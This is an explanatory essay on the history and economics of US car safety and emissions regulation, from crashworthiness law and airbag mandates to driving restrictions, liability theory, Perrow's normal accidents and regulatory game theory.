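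Because the case had ended before a trial, the judges took Larsen's allegations as true and sent the case back without finding that the Corvair was defective. But lawyers soon treated the decision as the start of a new doctrine. The 1976 ruling in *Polk v. Ford Motor Company* describes it as the landmark case on the "second collision", in which the occupant hits the inside of the car.

In a crashworthiness case, a jury decides after the injury and judges the design by what engineers could do at the time. A company is not liable for failing to invent something, so the law does not force companies to develop new technology as the exhaust limits did. The doctrine is most useful when a remedy exists and manufacturers have not adopted it. Energy-absorbing steering columns were such a remedy. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* includes a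 NHTSA list that credits them with saving 79,989 lives by 2012.

### Standard 208 and the airbag

Unlike a collapsible steering column, which protects every driver, a seat belt protects only people who fasten it. Lee and colleagues report in *Innovation and Technology Policy* that no more than 30% of American motorists wore one in 1970. Regulators had proposed in 1969 that cars should have what they called a passive restraint, which would protect people who did nothing.

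NHTSA issued the rule, Standard 208, in 1970. In the test, a carmaker put a dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall in the car and ran the car into a barrier, head-on or at any angle up to 30 degrees, at any speed up to 30 mph. The car passed if the dummy had none of the specified injuries. Carmakers had to protect people in the front seats by 1 July 1973 and in all seats a year later. Carmakers could choose the method, although the transport secretary had made clear that he meant airbags.

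An airbag has to open very fast. At 30 mph a car covers 44 feet a second, so if it stopped instantly, an unbelted person sitting two feet from the dashboard would reach it in about a twentieth of a second. The car's front crumples, which allows a little more time. In that time a sensor has to detect the crash and an inflator has to fill the bag with gas. The bag then lets the gas out as the person sinks into it, which spreads the force over a longer time and a larger area of the body.

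In October 1971 NHTSA weakened the requirement by letting carmakers install an ignition interlock instead, which prevented a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Ford chose the interlock. General Motors built 1,000 Chevrolets with airbags for field tests in the 1973 model year, ordered 100,000 sensor systems from a supplier, and offered airbags as an option on some models from 1974 to 1976. It sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags, even though those cars had no interlock, and then stopped offering the option.

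Chrysler had meanwhile challenged the rule in court, and in 1972 federal judges struck down most of it because the dummy test did not meet the 1966 Act's requirement to be "objective". Mashaw and Harfst point out that this flaw affected only airbags, automatic belts and padded interiors, so the interlock survived. Carmakers fitted it to their 1974 models, and drivers hated it. Safety campaigners estimated that it might save 10,000 lives a year, but in 1974 Congress banned it, along with any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The interlock met the deadline and worked as intended, but it failed because the public would not accept it, which no barrier test could have revealed.

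The government ordered passive restraints again in 1977. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981, partly because carmakers planned to comply mostly with automatic belts that people could detach. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in a case that the insurer State Farm had helped to bring. The Court accepted that an agency may change its policy, but found that NHTSA had not explained why it did not require airbags instead.

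In 1984 the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, reinstated the rule. Carmakers had to put passive restraints in 10% of their 1987 cars, 25% in 1988, 40% in 1989 and all of them in 1990. She also provided that the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws by April 1989. Many states passed belt laws, but too few of the laws met her conditions.

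Trading airbags for higher belt use had some logic. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) reports that airbags reduce drivers' risk of death by 11% across all crashes, and that lap-and-shoulder belts reduce the risk by 45% for people in the front seats. Persuading a quarter of unbelted drivers to buckle up would save about as many lives as giving all of them airbags, since a quarter of 45% is about 11%. In 1983 only 14% of drivers wore belts.

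Dole's rule still allowed automatic belts, but buyers believed airbags were safer. Chrysler made driver's airbags standard in all its American-built cars in 1988, and Ford began to install them in 1989. In 1991 Congress required airbags for the driver and front passenger in every car built from September 1997, which was 24 years after NHTSA's first deadline.

The cost turned out to be manageable. Abeles, Burke and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, found that carmakers tended to overestimate the cost in advance, sometimes deliberately, by assuming they would make few airbags. Government agencies and campaigners often underestimated it. The cost fell sharply with mass production, and the rules had little effect on car sales.

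### Lives saved and lives lost

NHTSA credits frontal airbags with saving more than 50,000 lives. The U.S. Department of Transportation estimates that seat belts and airbags together have prevented 425,000 deaths. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* puts the number of lives saved by all federal safety standards combined at more than 860,000 between 1968 and 2019.

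These are the government's estimates of the success of its own rules, and carmakers would have fitted some of the equipment anyway. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, put the cost of all the equipment at just over $1 trillion and its benefits, including quality of life, at $17.3 trillion. They attributed 63% of the net benefit to NHTSA's requirements and the rest to equipment that manufacturers supplied voluntarily. Even if the true share were half as large, the benefits of the rules would still have been many times their cost.

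Airbags also killed people. By January 2009 investigators had confirmed 296 deaths, mostly in crashes that the victims would probably have survived without the airbag. NHTSA's *Counts for Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* lists 191 children, 92 adult drivers and 13 adult passengers. Of the children, 29 were in rear-facing seats, which put a baby's head close to the airbag.

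The test was part of the cause. The Mercatus Center (1998) noted that Standard 208 included requirements to protect a man of average size. A bag that opens fast enough to catch an unbelted man at 30 mph hits anyone close to it very hard. Short drivers sat near the steering wheel, and braking before the crash threw unbelted children into the bag's path. More than 80% of the people who died were unbelted or improperly restrained. Regulators had wanted a device that did not depend on what the occupant did, but children in the front seat were in danger unless they were properly restrained.

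Airbags saved far more people than they killed, but the balance varied a great deal between groups. In November 1996 NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,500 drivers and 164 passengers, and it had identified 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag had killed a child. That is about five passengers saved for each child killed. The ratio for children alone was worse, because the 164 passengers included adults.

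NHTSA and the carmakers responded with public warnings, switches to turn off some passenger airbags and, from the 1998 models, less powerful bags. In 1996, 78% of parents thought that a child of eight or under could safely ride in front of an airbag, but by 2002, 18% did. In 2008 investigators confirmed a single death. Parents moved their children to the back seat while engineers were redesigning the bags, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

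### Why the exhaust rules worked sooner

Carmakers put catalysts in most new cars within five years of the 1970 law but took about 20 years to adopt airbags widely. Two groups of researchers with ties to Carnegie Mellon University disagree about why.

Gerard and Lave argue that politics and the regulatory process explain the different outcomes for airbags and catalysts, and that airbags were no harder or costlier to adopt. As Lee and colleagues summarise the argument, EPA needed an act of Congress to grant long delays, whereas NHTSA could postpone its own deadlines, so carmakers had more to gain from fighting NHTSA.

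Gerard and Lave treat airbags and catalysts as available technologies because General Motors had airbags in cars by 1973 and the industry had catalysts by 1975. Lee and colleagues reply that introducing a device does not show that carmakers and their suppliers have mastered it, so researchers should examine the technologies themselves and not treat them as a "black box".

To do so, they compared 2,108 US patents on emission control with 6,357 on car safety. The totals alone are of little use because the safety search also covered tyres, bumpers and theft. As in their study of the exhaust limits, they then tested whether patenting rose with the cost of the required equipment. They used the logarithm of cost, so a coefficient of 0.907 for airbags means that a 10% rise in cost was associated with about 9% more patents (1.1 to the power 0.907 is 1.09). The table converts their other coefficients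 the same way.

| Technology | Patents | Change in patents with a 10% rise in cost | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emission control | 2,108 | −0.8% | No |
| All car safety | 6,357 | +3.5% | Yes |
| Airbags | 2,342 | +9.0% | Yes |
| Seat belts | 1,483 | +3.7% | No |

If the patent counts are taken at face value, the rules stimulated invention in safety but not in emissions, the opposite of what one would expect from the results on the road. Lee and colleagues think the emissions figure is misleading because the average includes the 1980s, when no new limits were coming. They also found that safety and emissions patenting rose and fell at much the same times. If they are right, their patent counts cannot explain why one rule succeeded so much sooner than the other.

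Their year-by-year estimates for airbags are more informative. Adjusted for cost and for car patents in general, airbag patenting peaked in 1971 and was 92% lower by 1976. Emissions patenting kept rising over those years and peaked in 1976. Inventors thus turned away from airbags while NHTSA was allowing alternatives and losing in court, but kept working on emissions while strict limits were approaching. This supports Gerard and Lave, although weak sales or technical setbacks could also have discouraged work on airbags.

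The state of the two technologies in the early 1970s supports the same conclusion, because catalysts were not obviously closer to mass production than airbags. When EPA first refused to delay the exhaust limits in 1972, only one test car had met them, while General Motors was able to build 1,000 cars with airbags for the following model year.

The two agencies also made different concessions. EPA's interim limits still led carmakers to fit catalysts, whereas NHTSA's alternative, the interlock, didn't require an airbag. Carmakers noticed the difference. Abeles and colleagues list as a barrier to adoption the belief that the industry could defeat the airbag rule.

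Mashaw and Harfst put more of the blame on judges. NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. The courts wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, which NHTSA could hardly supply for equipment that few cars had. The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, had let EPA rely on forecasts. Mashaw and Harfst's explanation adds to Gerard and Lave's, because an agency that often loses in court cannot make a deadline credible.

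Politics and law therefore explain the delay better than engineering does. But Lee and colleagues are right that a device that works may still need refinement, as the deaths of children showed. Carmakers had almost two decades to refine the airbag before most of them sold it, but waiting did not solve that problem. NHTSA did not confirm the first death until 1991, after large numbers of airbags were on the road.

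### Two mandates to prevent the crash

Reducing injury in crashes still leaves a large risk. An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). More than 7,000 pedestrians die in a typical year, and an airbag inside the car doesn't protect them. Regulators have therefore returned to the older goal of preventing crashes, now by having the car correct the driver.

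Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an obstacle and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to make it standard by 2022. This was typical of NHTSA's later approach. Mashaw and Harfst found that since about 2000 the agency had mostly required technology that carmakers were already installing. But in 2024 NHTSA issued a rule that requires much more. Cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. They must also brake automatically for a vehicle at up to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph, by day and at night.

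The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, told Congress that avoiding contact at 62 mph was practically impossible with available technology. It preferred the European approach, which also accepts braking that only makes a collision less severe. NHTSA rejected most of the group's objections in November 2024, and the Alliance sued in January 2025.

Much of the disagreement arises because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. With hard braking, a car needs about 11 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 49 metres from 62 mph. At higher speeds, the system must therefore decide to brake much earlier, when the driver may still be about to steer around the obstacle, and braking hard unnecessarily can cause a rear-end crash. But a car that slows from 62 to 30 mph before impact has already lost about three-quarters of its kinetic energy. The Alliance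 was in effect asking NHTSA to accept a less severe crash in situations where the rule requires the car to avoid one.

The mandate takes full effect in September 2029, according to The Crash Report, a website on vehicle safety. The site cites NHTSA's estimate that the mandate will eventually prevent 360 deaths and 24,000 injuries a year. Those 360 deaths are about 1% of current road deaths, partly because most new cars already have simpler systems. Old cars will stay on the road for years, so the site forecasts the full benefit for about 2046.

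The mandate on impaired driving could save far more people, but it depends on less mature technology that industry still has to perfect. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require equipment in new cars that detects a drunk or otherwise impaired driver, without any action by the driver, and prevents or limits the use of the car. Congress estimated that this could save more than 9,400 lives a year, about a quarter of the number of traffic deaths in 2025. Like licensing, the mandate restricts the use of cars.

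The main objection to drunk-driving detectors is the risk of false alarms. If Americans make 500 million car trips a day and a detector wrongly stops one sober driver in 1,000, it would strand 500,000 people every day, some of them on the way to hospital. Congress banned the seat-belt interlock in 1974 even though drivers could start the car by fastening their belts. A sober driver wrongly stopped by a detector would have no such simple remedy. A detector that only limited the car's speed would do less harm when it was wrong, but it would let more drunk drivers onto the road.

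NHTSA asked for technical information in January 2024 but missed its deadline that November for a final rule. The law allows up to three more years if the agency cannot write a practicable standard.

### A duty to make software fail safely

Software now controls braking, which raises the question the judges faced in *Larsen*. In *Crashworthy Code*, Choi (2019) observes that software makers have escaped liability for decades, mostly because crashing laptop programs injured nobody. But software failures in self-driving cars, delivery drones and networked medical devices can kill people. Choi argues that courts will make little progress while they ask whether the code should have been free of errors.

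Choi argues that large programs are so complex that programmers cannot guarantee they will never crash. Programmers can spend heavily on testing and still miss an error "so basic a jury would be appalled", a phrase the legal scholar Margot Kaminski quotes in her favourable review for Jotwell. A court therefore cannot infer from a bad error that the programmers were careless. Choi proposes that courts instead apply the crashworthiness doctrine and examine whether the manufacturer used known methods of fault tolerance, which limit the damage between the start of a software failure and its end. For instance, if a self-driving car's main program failed, the car might switch to a simpler backup that brought it to a stop at the roadside.

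This would make the manufacturer responsible for something it can control, but it would also leave some victims without compensation. If a car's software failed, its backup worked as well as any could, and a pedestrian still died, the family might recover nothing from the manufacturer. Supporters of strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, argue that manufacturers can prevent accidents most cheaply and can spread the cost over all their customers. Choi considers strict liability impracticable. Others would shield companies from liability so that they can develop new products. A more conventional group thinks existing law on negligence and defective products can handle software without a special doctrine.

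The claim that perfect code is impossible also needs qualifying. Programmers can prove mathematically that some programs have certain properties, and Choi discusses attempts to require formal languages in aviation and national security. If such proofs became cheap, a company that had not used them could no longer call an error unavoidable. *Larsen* allows for this because it ties the manufacturer's duty to the state of the art, which changes.

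A harder problem is that protective equipment needs a signal that something has gone wrong. An airbag's sensor measures sudden deceleration, which rarely happens except in a crash. A backup program can take over when the main one stops responding. But a program can also run normally and produce a wrong result, and a chatbot's hallucination looks like any other sentence in its reply. A court could not expect a developer to limit the harm from such an error unless the developer had a way to detect it.

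## Restricting use when failure is treated as permanent

A regulator that can't prevent a failure or limit the damage can still reduce how often people take the risk. The Clean Air Act led EPA to try this. In January 1973, while carmakers were still fighting the exhaust limits, EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, proposed cutting driving in the Los Angeles region by 82% from May to October, mainly by rationing petrol.

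### How EPA arrived at 82%

Ruckelshaus had taken the job two years earlier believing that government knew what technology it needed and that "mild coercion" would be enough, he recalls in EPA's oral history *William D. Ruckelshaus*. Within about three months he doubted it. States had until 1975 to meet the national health limits, or until 1977 with an extension. California's plan showed that Los Angeles would still not meet the smog limit in 1985, so EPA rejected the plan and had to write its own. According to Downing and Brady's *Implementing the Clean Air Act* (1978), the city of Riverside and others sued over the delay, and a judge gave EPA until 15 January 1973.

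EPA's analysts started from the region's worst hourly reading in 1970, which was 0.62 parts per million of oxidants, the irritant gases in smog. The national limit was 0.08. They assumed that oxidants rise and fall in proportion to the hydrocarbons that help to form them, so the required cut in hydrocarbons was:

1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.62 = 87%

They then subtracted everything that equipment could achieve by 1977, and the rest had to come from less driving. The final plan, in the Federal Register (1973), gives a later version of the calculation.

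| Los Angeles region, 1977 | Reactive hydrocarbons, tons a day |
|---|---|
| Filling stations, dry cleaners and other fixed sources | 236 |
| Savings from vapour recovery and solvent controls | −164 |
| Vehicles and other mobile sources | 613 |
| Savings from catalysts on used cars, and inspections | −103 |
| Savings from limits on motorcycles | −24 |
| Savings from 14% less driving (bus lanes, parking charges) | −61 |
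| Remaining emissions | 497 |
| Allowed emissions | 112 |

Mobile sources, mostly cars, accounted for 425 of the 497 tons remaining after all the other measures. To meet the limit, they could emit only about 40 tons, so their emissions had to fall by another 90%.

Because cuts in driving had to make up whatever the other measures didn't achieve, small changes in the estimates greatly changed how much driving had to be cut. In Downing and Brady's example, a 93% cut in hydrocarbons would have lowered peak smog by 90% and required 90% less driving. An 82% cut would have lowered people's total exposure to smog by 90% and required only 20% less driving.

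Downing (1975), in *Controlling Oxidants in Los Angeles*, reports that EPA had misread the main study behind the health limit. EPA's summary said that asthmatics suffered at 0.10 parts per million, but the study had found effects only at 0.25. Downing, an economist on the EPA task force for the plan, also mentions animal experiments suggesting that no level was safe. EPA reviewed the evidence and kept the limit at 0.08.

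### The reaction, the court case and the retreat

In a speech that January, *The Environmental Protection Agency's Proposal for Implementation of Air Quality Standards*, Muskie (1973) reminded senators that their committee had warned Congress in its 1970 report to expect restrictions on up to 75% of traffic in some large cities. He added that Los Angeles would exceed the health limit even if every car there met the new exhaust standards. He blamed carmakers for refusing to consider other engines, and Congress for refusing to spend fuel taxes on public transport.

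Hardly anyone took the plan seriously. After three weeks of public hearings, Downing judged that people would accept at most a 20% to 30% cut in driving, and would prefer bus lanes, petrol taxes and parking restrictions to rationing. Even the Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for something milder. Cost estimates from a RAND Corporation model help explain why. Bringing peak smog down to 0.25 parts per million by 1977 would have cost each family about $200 a year, but reaching 0.08 would have cost $2,000 to $3,500.

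Milder measures also failed. In October 1973 EPA's new administrator, Russell Train, said cities could cut driving by 10% to 20% without undue disruption, according to EPA's *Transportation Controls Established in Major Urban Areas to Lower Air Pollution Levels* (1973). One of his tools was a parking charge. In central Los Angeles it would have been $450 a year by 1976 for each of more than 90,000 spaces, according to *The Guardian* (Williams, 1993), a history published by EPA. Business and labour leaders protested together, and EPA withdrew the charge in January 1974.

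Petrol rationing stayed in the final plan as a last resort, although EPA wrote there that it did not consider massive rationing "either socially acceptable or enforceable". California and several of its cities asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to strike down the rationing rule. Environmental Law Reporter's *City of Santa Rosa v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) reproduces the ruling. When the judges asked how much petrol EPA would have to withhold in 1977, the agency forecast a 100% cut in all five regions the rule covered. If California halved certain other emissions, San Diego would need a 68% cut, but Los Angeles would still need 100%.

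EPA also told the judges it never expected the rule to take effect, and asked them to wait for Congress to change the law. They refused and upheld the rule. The Act let EPA consider social disruption when deciding whether to grant the two-year extension, but not afterwards. The judges sympathised with the cities but told them only Congress could help. Three months later the Supreme Court took a similar view of infeasibility in *Union Electric*.

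Justice Powell doubted in that case that anyone would carry out such a law, and he was right about Los Angeles. The deadline of 31 May 1977 passed without rationing. Congress then postponed the deadline, to as late as 1987 for the cities with the worst smog.

Los Angeles's air became much cleaner without rationing. In 2012 Carsten Warneke and colleagues, working with the US agency NOAA, compared measurements of the region's air from 1960 to 2010. Levels of hydrocarbons and related compounds from vehicles had fallen by about 98%, or 7.5% a year, while fuel use had roughly tripled. At that rate an 87% cut takes about 26 years, so a city starting in 1970 would reach it in about 1996.

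EPA was therefore right that equipment could not solve the problem by 1977. Because improvements after that deadline could not count toward meeting it, the deadline had the same effect as assuming that exhaust would always be dirty, although EPA's plan never made that assumption. Smog has fallen more slowly than hydrocarbons, and the region still does not meet the federal ozone limit, which EPA has since redefined.

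### Speed limits and licences for young drivers

Americans did accept one restriction on driving in those years. After the Arab oil embargo, Congress set a national speed limit of 55 mph in January 1974 to save fuel. Road deaths fell by about 16% that year, or roughly 9,000. Part of the drop came from fuel shortages and a recession, which reduced driving. A National Research Council committee estimated in 1984 that slower driving had saved 3,000 to 5,000 lives in the first year and was still saving 2,000 to 4,000 a year.

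The committee estimated that the limit added about a billion hours of driving each year. If it saved 3,000 lives a year, that was about 333,000 hours, or 38 years, of extra driving for each life saved. Resentment was strongest in western states, where distances are long, and by the 1980s most drivers on rural interstates were breaking the limit. Congress let states raise it on those roads to 65 mph in 1987 and abolished the national limit in 1995.

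In a 2009 study of the repeal, Lee Friedman, Donald Hedeker and Elihu Richter used federal records of fatal crashes from 1995 to 2005 and accounted for when each state had raised its limits. They attributed a 3.2% rise in road deaths to the higher limits, or about 12,500 deaths, with the largest increase, 9.1%, on rural interstates. Charles Lave and Patrick Elias had reached the opposite conclusion about the 1987 change, finding that statewide death rates fell by 3.4% to 5.1% in states that adopted 65 mph. They suggested that drivers had switched to safer roads and that police had been freed for more useful work. Friedman and colleagues counted deaths on all types of road, so a shift of traffic between roads does not easily explain their result, but they could not rule out other differences between states.

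Graduated licensing restricts only the riskiest drivers. A teenager first drives under supervision, then alone but not late at night or with several young passengers, and later without conditions. Florida introduced the first full US system in 1996, and other states followed. Li-Hui Chen, Susan Baker and Guohua Li compared states with and without such systems from 1994 to 2004. They found that 16-year-old drivers had 11% fewer fatal crashes on average in states with a system, and around 20% fewer under the most comprehensive ones.

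Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall also looked at older teenagers, using crashes from 1986 to 2007. The strongest systems were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes per head among 16-year-olds but 12% more among 18-year-olds. They found no significant change for ages 16 to 19 combined. Some teenagers may wait until 18, when most of the restrictions no longer apply, and then start driving alone with little practice. If so, the systems postponed many of the crashes instead of preventing them.

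### Mexico City's one-day ban

In November 1989 Mexico City banned most cars from its streets one weekday a week, based on the last digit of the number plate. If drivers had stayed at home or taken the bus, weekday car traffic could have fallen by up to a fifth. The police enforced the ban with heavy fines, and most drivers obeyed it.

In 2008, the economist Lucas Davis tested the ban's effect on air quality. Using hourly pollution readings from 1986 to 1993, and adjusting for weather, season and time of day, he found no sudden drop in any pollutant when the ban began. The number of registered cars rose, with a larger share of old, dirty ones, and he found no increase in the use of public transport.

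Households had bought a second car with a different plate, which let them drive every day and use both cars on three weekdays out of five. Gunnar Eskeland and Tarhan Feyzioglu, economists who studied the ban for the World Bank, reported that Mexico City sent 74,000 used cars a year to the rest of the country before the ban and took in 85,000 a year afterwards. Davis's method would miss a gradual improvement, but the growth in car ownership makes one unlikely. When the city extended the ban to Saturdays in 2008, he again found no benefit.

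### Keeping thalidomide away from pregnancy

Thalidomide is closer to a permanent failure than car exhaust was. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It injured an estimated 10,000 or more babies, many of whom were born with shortened limbs, before companies withdrew it in the early 1960s. The molecule comes in two mirror-image forms, and the body turns each into the other. A manufacturer therefore cannot make the drug safe by selling only one form, even if only the other is harmful, as some researchers hoped.

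In 1998 US regulators approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, and doctors soon used it mainly against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Its maker, Celgene, had to register every prescriber, pharmacy and patient. Women who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Pharmacists could supply no more than 28 days' treatment at a time, and only with a new prescription.

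By 2004 about 124,000 patients had registered, but only about 6,000 of them were women who could become pregnant, according to a review by Kathleen Uhl and colleagues. Researchers had found no American baby with thalidomide injuries under the programme. This is a good result, but most prescriptions carried no such risk because the typical patient was an older person with cancer.

Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, is a harder test of such controls because many of its users are young women. In 2006 US regulators replaced a looser scheme with controls much like those for thalidomide. Jaejin Shin and colleagues examined the records of 9,912 women in a Californian health system and found 3.1 pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment under the old scheme and 2.7 under the new one, a difference that could be due to chance.

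### Liability for the amount of an activity

A pregnant patient is barred from taking thalidomide even if she takes every precaution. Most accident law treats precautions differently. Under a negligence rule, a person who took reasonable care pays nothing for harm that happens anyway. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that people under this rule take enough care but do too much of the risky activity.

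Suppose each trip by a lorry requires $1 of care and still causes an average of $2 of harm to other people. The owner can make four trips, worth $5, $4, $2.50 and $1.50 to him. Under a negligence rule, he takes care, owes nothing for accidents and makes all four trips, because each is worth more than $1. But each trip costs society $3, so the last two cost more than they are worth. The four trips together are worth $13 and cost $12, a net gain of $1.

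Under strict liability, the owner still takes care, because it reduces what he owes, but he now stops after two trips. These are worth $9 and cost $6, so society gains $3. In general, a person keeps adding trips until:

- under negligence, the value of the last trip = the cost of care;
- under strict liability, the value of the last trip = the cost of care + the expected harm.

A court could in theory call the third trip negligent, but it would have to know what every trip was worth to the person who made it. Strict liability leaves that judgement to the owner. But it gives victims who receive full compensation no reason to cut back their own activity, such as cycling on a road full of lorries. Shavell proved that no liability rule leads both injurers and victims to choose the right amount of activity. Strict liability also deters only people who can afford to pay damages.

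Exhaust limits resemble negligence in this respect. Once a car meets the per-mile limit, nobody pays for the remaining pollution, so the limit gives drivers no reason to drive less. A tax on emissions would work more like strict liability.

American law reserves strict liability mainly for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. The current *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, sets two conditions for this category. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be common. Driving might meet the first but fails the second. An older version listed six factors, including whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, whether the place was suitable and how valuable the activity was to the community.

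In a 1990 case, a tank car had leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a railway yard near Chicago. The railway wanted the company that had shipped the chemical to pay the $981,000 clean-up cost, even if the company had not been careless. Judge Richard Posner, drawing on Shavell's work, refused to require this because carelessness had probably caused the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. He also doubted that shippers could keep such chemicals out of big cities, because railway lines meet there and a longer route might be no safer.

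The legal test depends only on what reasonable care can do today. If a better tank car came into use, a risk that once justified strict liability might no longer justify it.

### Perrow's case for giving up some technologies

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no amount of care can rule out accidents in some systems. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. Other instruments misled the operators into thinking the reactor had too much water, so they cut the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was minor by itself, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

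Perrow thought that such accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. By complex he meant that the parts interact in ways operators cannot anticipate, and by tightly coupled he meant that trouble in one part spreads to others too fast for anyone to intervene. Operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise on the spot, whereas a tightly coupled system needs strict central control, and he argued that no organisation can provide both. Adding safety devices may not help, because they are further parts that can interact. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal installed for safety came loose and blocked the coolant.

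Perrow would have kept some technologies even though he thought accidents in them were inevitable. His recommendations also depended on how many people an accident could kill and what it would cost to do without the technology. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and kept genetic engineering and some shipping under much tighter restrictions. He thought chemical plants, aviation, mining and cars were worth improving with modest effort.

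Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear plant. On a carrier, officers give orders in routine work, but during a landing even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop the operation. The crew switches between central control and local judgement, which Perrow had said no organisation could do. The crews also trained constantly and had several people check the same thing.

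In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. He expected the record to support the Berkeley group, because no weapon had ever gone off by accident, but he found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin as an order to take off, and pilots started towards the runway in nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them.

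Sagan mostly agreed with Perrow, but others have questioned whether the theory explains many accidents. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out that a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and that a proper warning could have prepared the operators at Three Mile Island. The theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that a system with a clean record has not run long enough to have an accident.

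Both sides may be right, because the Berkeley group showed that good organisations can make accidents rare, while Perrow claimed that they can never make them impossible. The choice between restricting a technology and improving it depends on how rare the accidents are, how bad they would be and what people would use instead. When Germany closed nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011, it burned more coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

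### Why some restrictions hold

The quality of the substitute also explains much of how drivers responded to restrictions. In Los Angeles, Downing found that even free buses would have drawn few people out of their cars, and that driving would have had to cost at least three times as much to cut traffic enough. In Mexico City, the easiest substitute for a banned car was another car. Most thalidomide patients needed no substitute because the rules let them keep taking the drug.

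Enforcement is easier when few people handle the product. A registered pharmacist can refuse to fill a prescription, and loses the right to sell the drug if he breaks the rules. Petrol rationing would have had to control millions of drivers and thousands of filling stations. According to Time, the US government estimated during the Second World War that 5% of petrol went through the black market and that 15% of the coupons for unlimited supplies were fake. Pharmacy controls also stop working once patients share their pills. In 1996 Eduardo Castilla and colleagues reported 34 children born with thalidomide injuries in South America after 1965, mostly in parts of Brazil where leprosy was common and the drug was easy to get.

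Restrictions also last longer when the people they burden are few or have little political power. Sixteen-year-olds cannot vote, and many of their parents support graduated licensing. The 55 mph limit annoyed nearly every driver in the West, and most of the people it saved never knew it. The equipment in EPA's California plan would have cost poorer drivers most, because they owned the older cars that needed it. But not everyone opposed such plans. In *South Terminal Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (OpenJurist), a 1974 case about a similar plan for Boston, the city government supported EPA against the companies suing it.

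Williams concludes that the surviving parts of the 1970 law were the ones people felt less directly. Drivers defeated the parking charge and never faced rationing, but carmakers still had to clean up their cars' exhaust.

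## Who holds the evidence on feasibility, and how tests are gamed

To choose sensibly between cleaner cars and less driving, EPA had to know how clean cars could become. Most of the people who knew worked for carmakers, which would have to pay for the improvement. Carmakers also ran most of the test vehicles EPA relied on in its 1972 ruling on the exhaust deadline. A company in this position can mislead a regulator by doing little research and then truthfully reporting that it has no solution.

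### Why a company may hold back research

*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) uses game theory to analyse this problem. According to a summary in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006), Yao assumed that an industry decides jointly how much to invest. The regulator in the model cannot commit to a standard in advance and does not know how much the industry could achieve. If progress is slow, the regulator can't tell whether the problem is hard or the industry has made little effort. The industry therefore has a reason to invest too little.

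In Puller's own model, the regulator and the companies act in turn:

1. The regulator announces a future standard that may be too expensive to meet with existing technology.
2. Each company decides how much to spend on research that would make compliance cheaper.
3. The regulator sees the results and resets the standard at the level that is now best for society.
4. The companies compete for customers, with costs that depend on the final standard and their own technology.

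At step 2 the companies can predict step 3. Suppose only one company makes the product, no buyer would pay more than $100 for it, and each unit does $40 of pollution damage. With Puller's equations and parameters, the regulator requires a company that does no research to cut pollution by 77%, which costs it $16.90 a unit. A moderate research programme would lower that cost to $14.60 if the standard stayed the same. But the regulator would see that deeper cuts had become cheaper and require 88%, which would raise the cost to $17.40. Paying for the research would leave the company worse off, so it does none.

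If the regulator could commit to a 90% cut from the start, the company would do the research, because successful research could no longer lead to a tighter standard. In Puller's example, commitment achieves 98% of the possible gain to society, compared with 83% without it.

Competition changes the result because if one of two similar companies holds back, the other can innovate and prompt the regulator to tighten the standard for both, which raises the first company's costs. With two competitors, the regulator achieves 99% of the possible gain even without commitment. This works only if companies can keep their inventions to themselves. When at least 80% of each company's technology passes freely to its competitor, neither does any research.

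Puller does not claim that these figures apply to a real industry, and the results depend on the equations he chose. The regulator in his model also knows every company's costs, which real regulators rarely do.

Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, noticed a different problem with this kind of reasoning. If companies always expected the government to back down, they would never invest, yet American carmakers did eventually install pollution controls. Kleit attributes this to their uncertainty about whether the government would back down. An agency may want to enforce even a wasteful standard, and a president who would prefer to relax it may be unable to overrule the agency.

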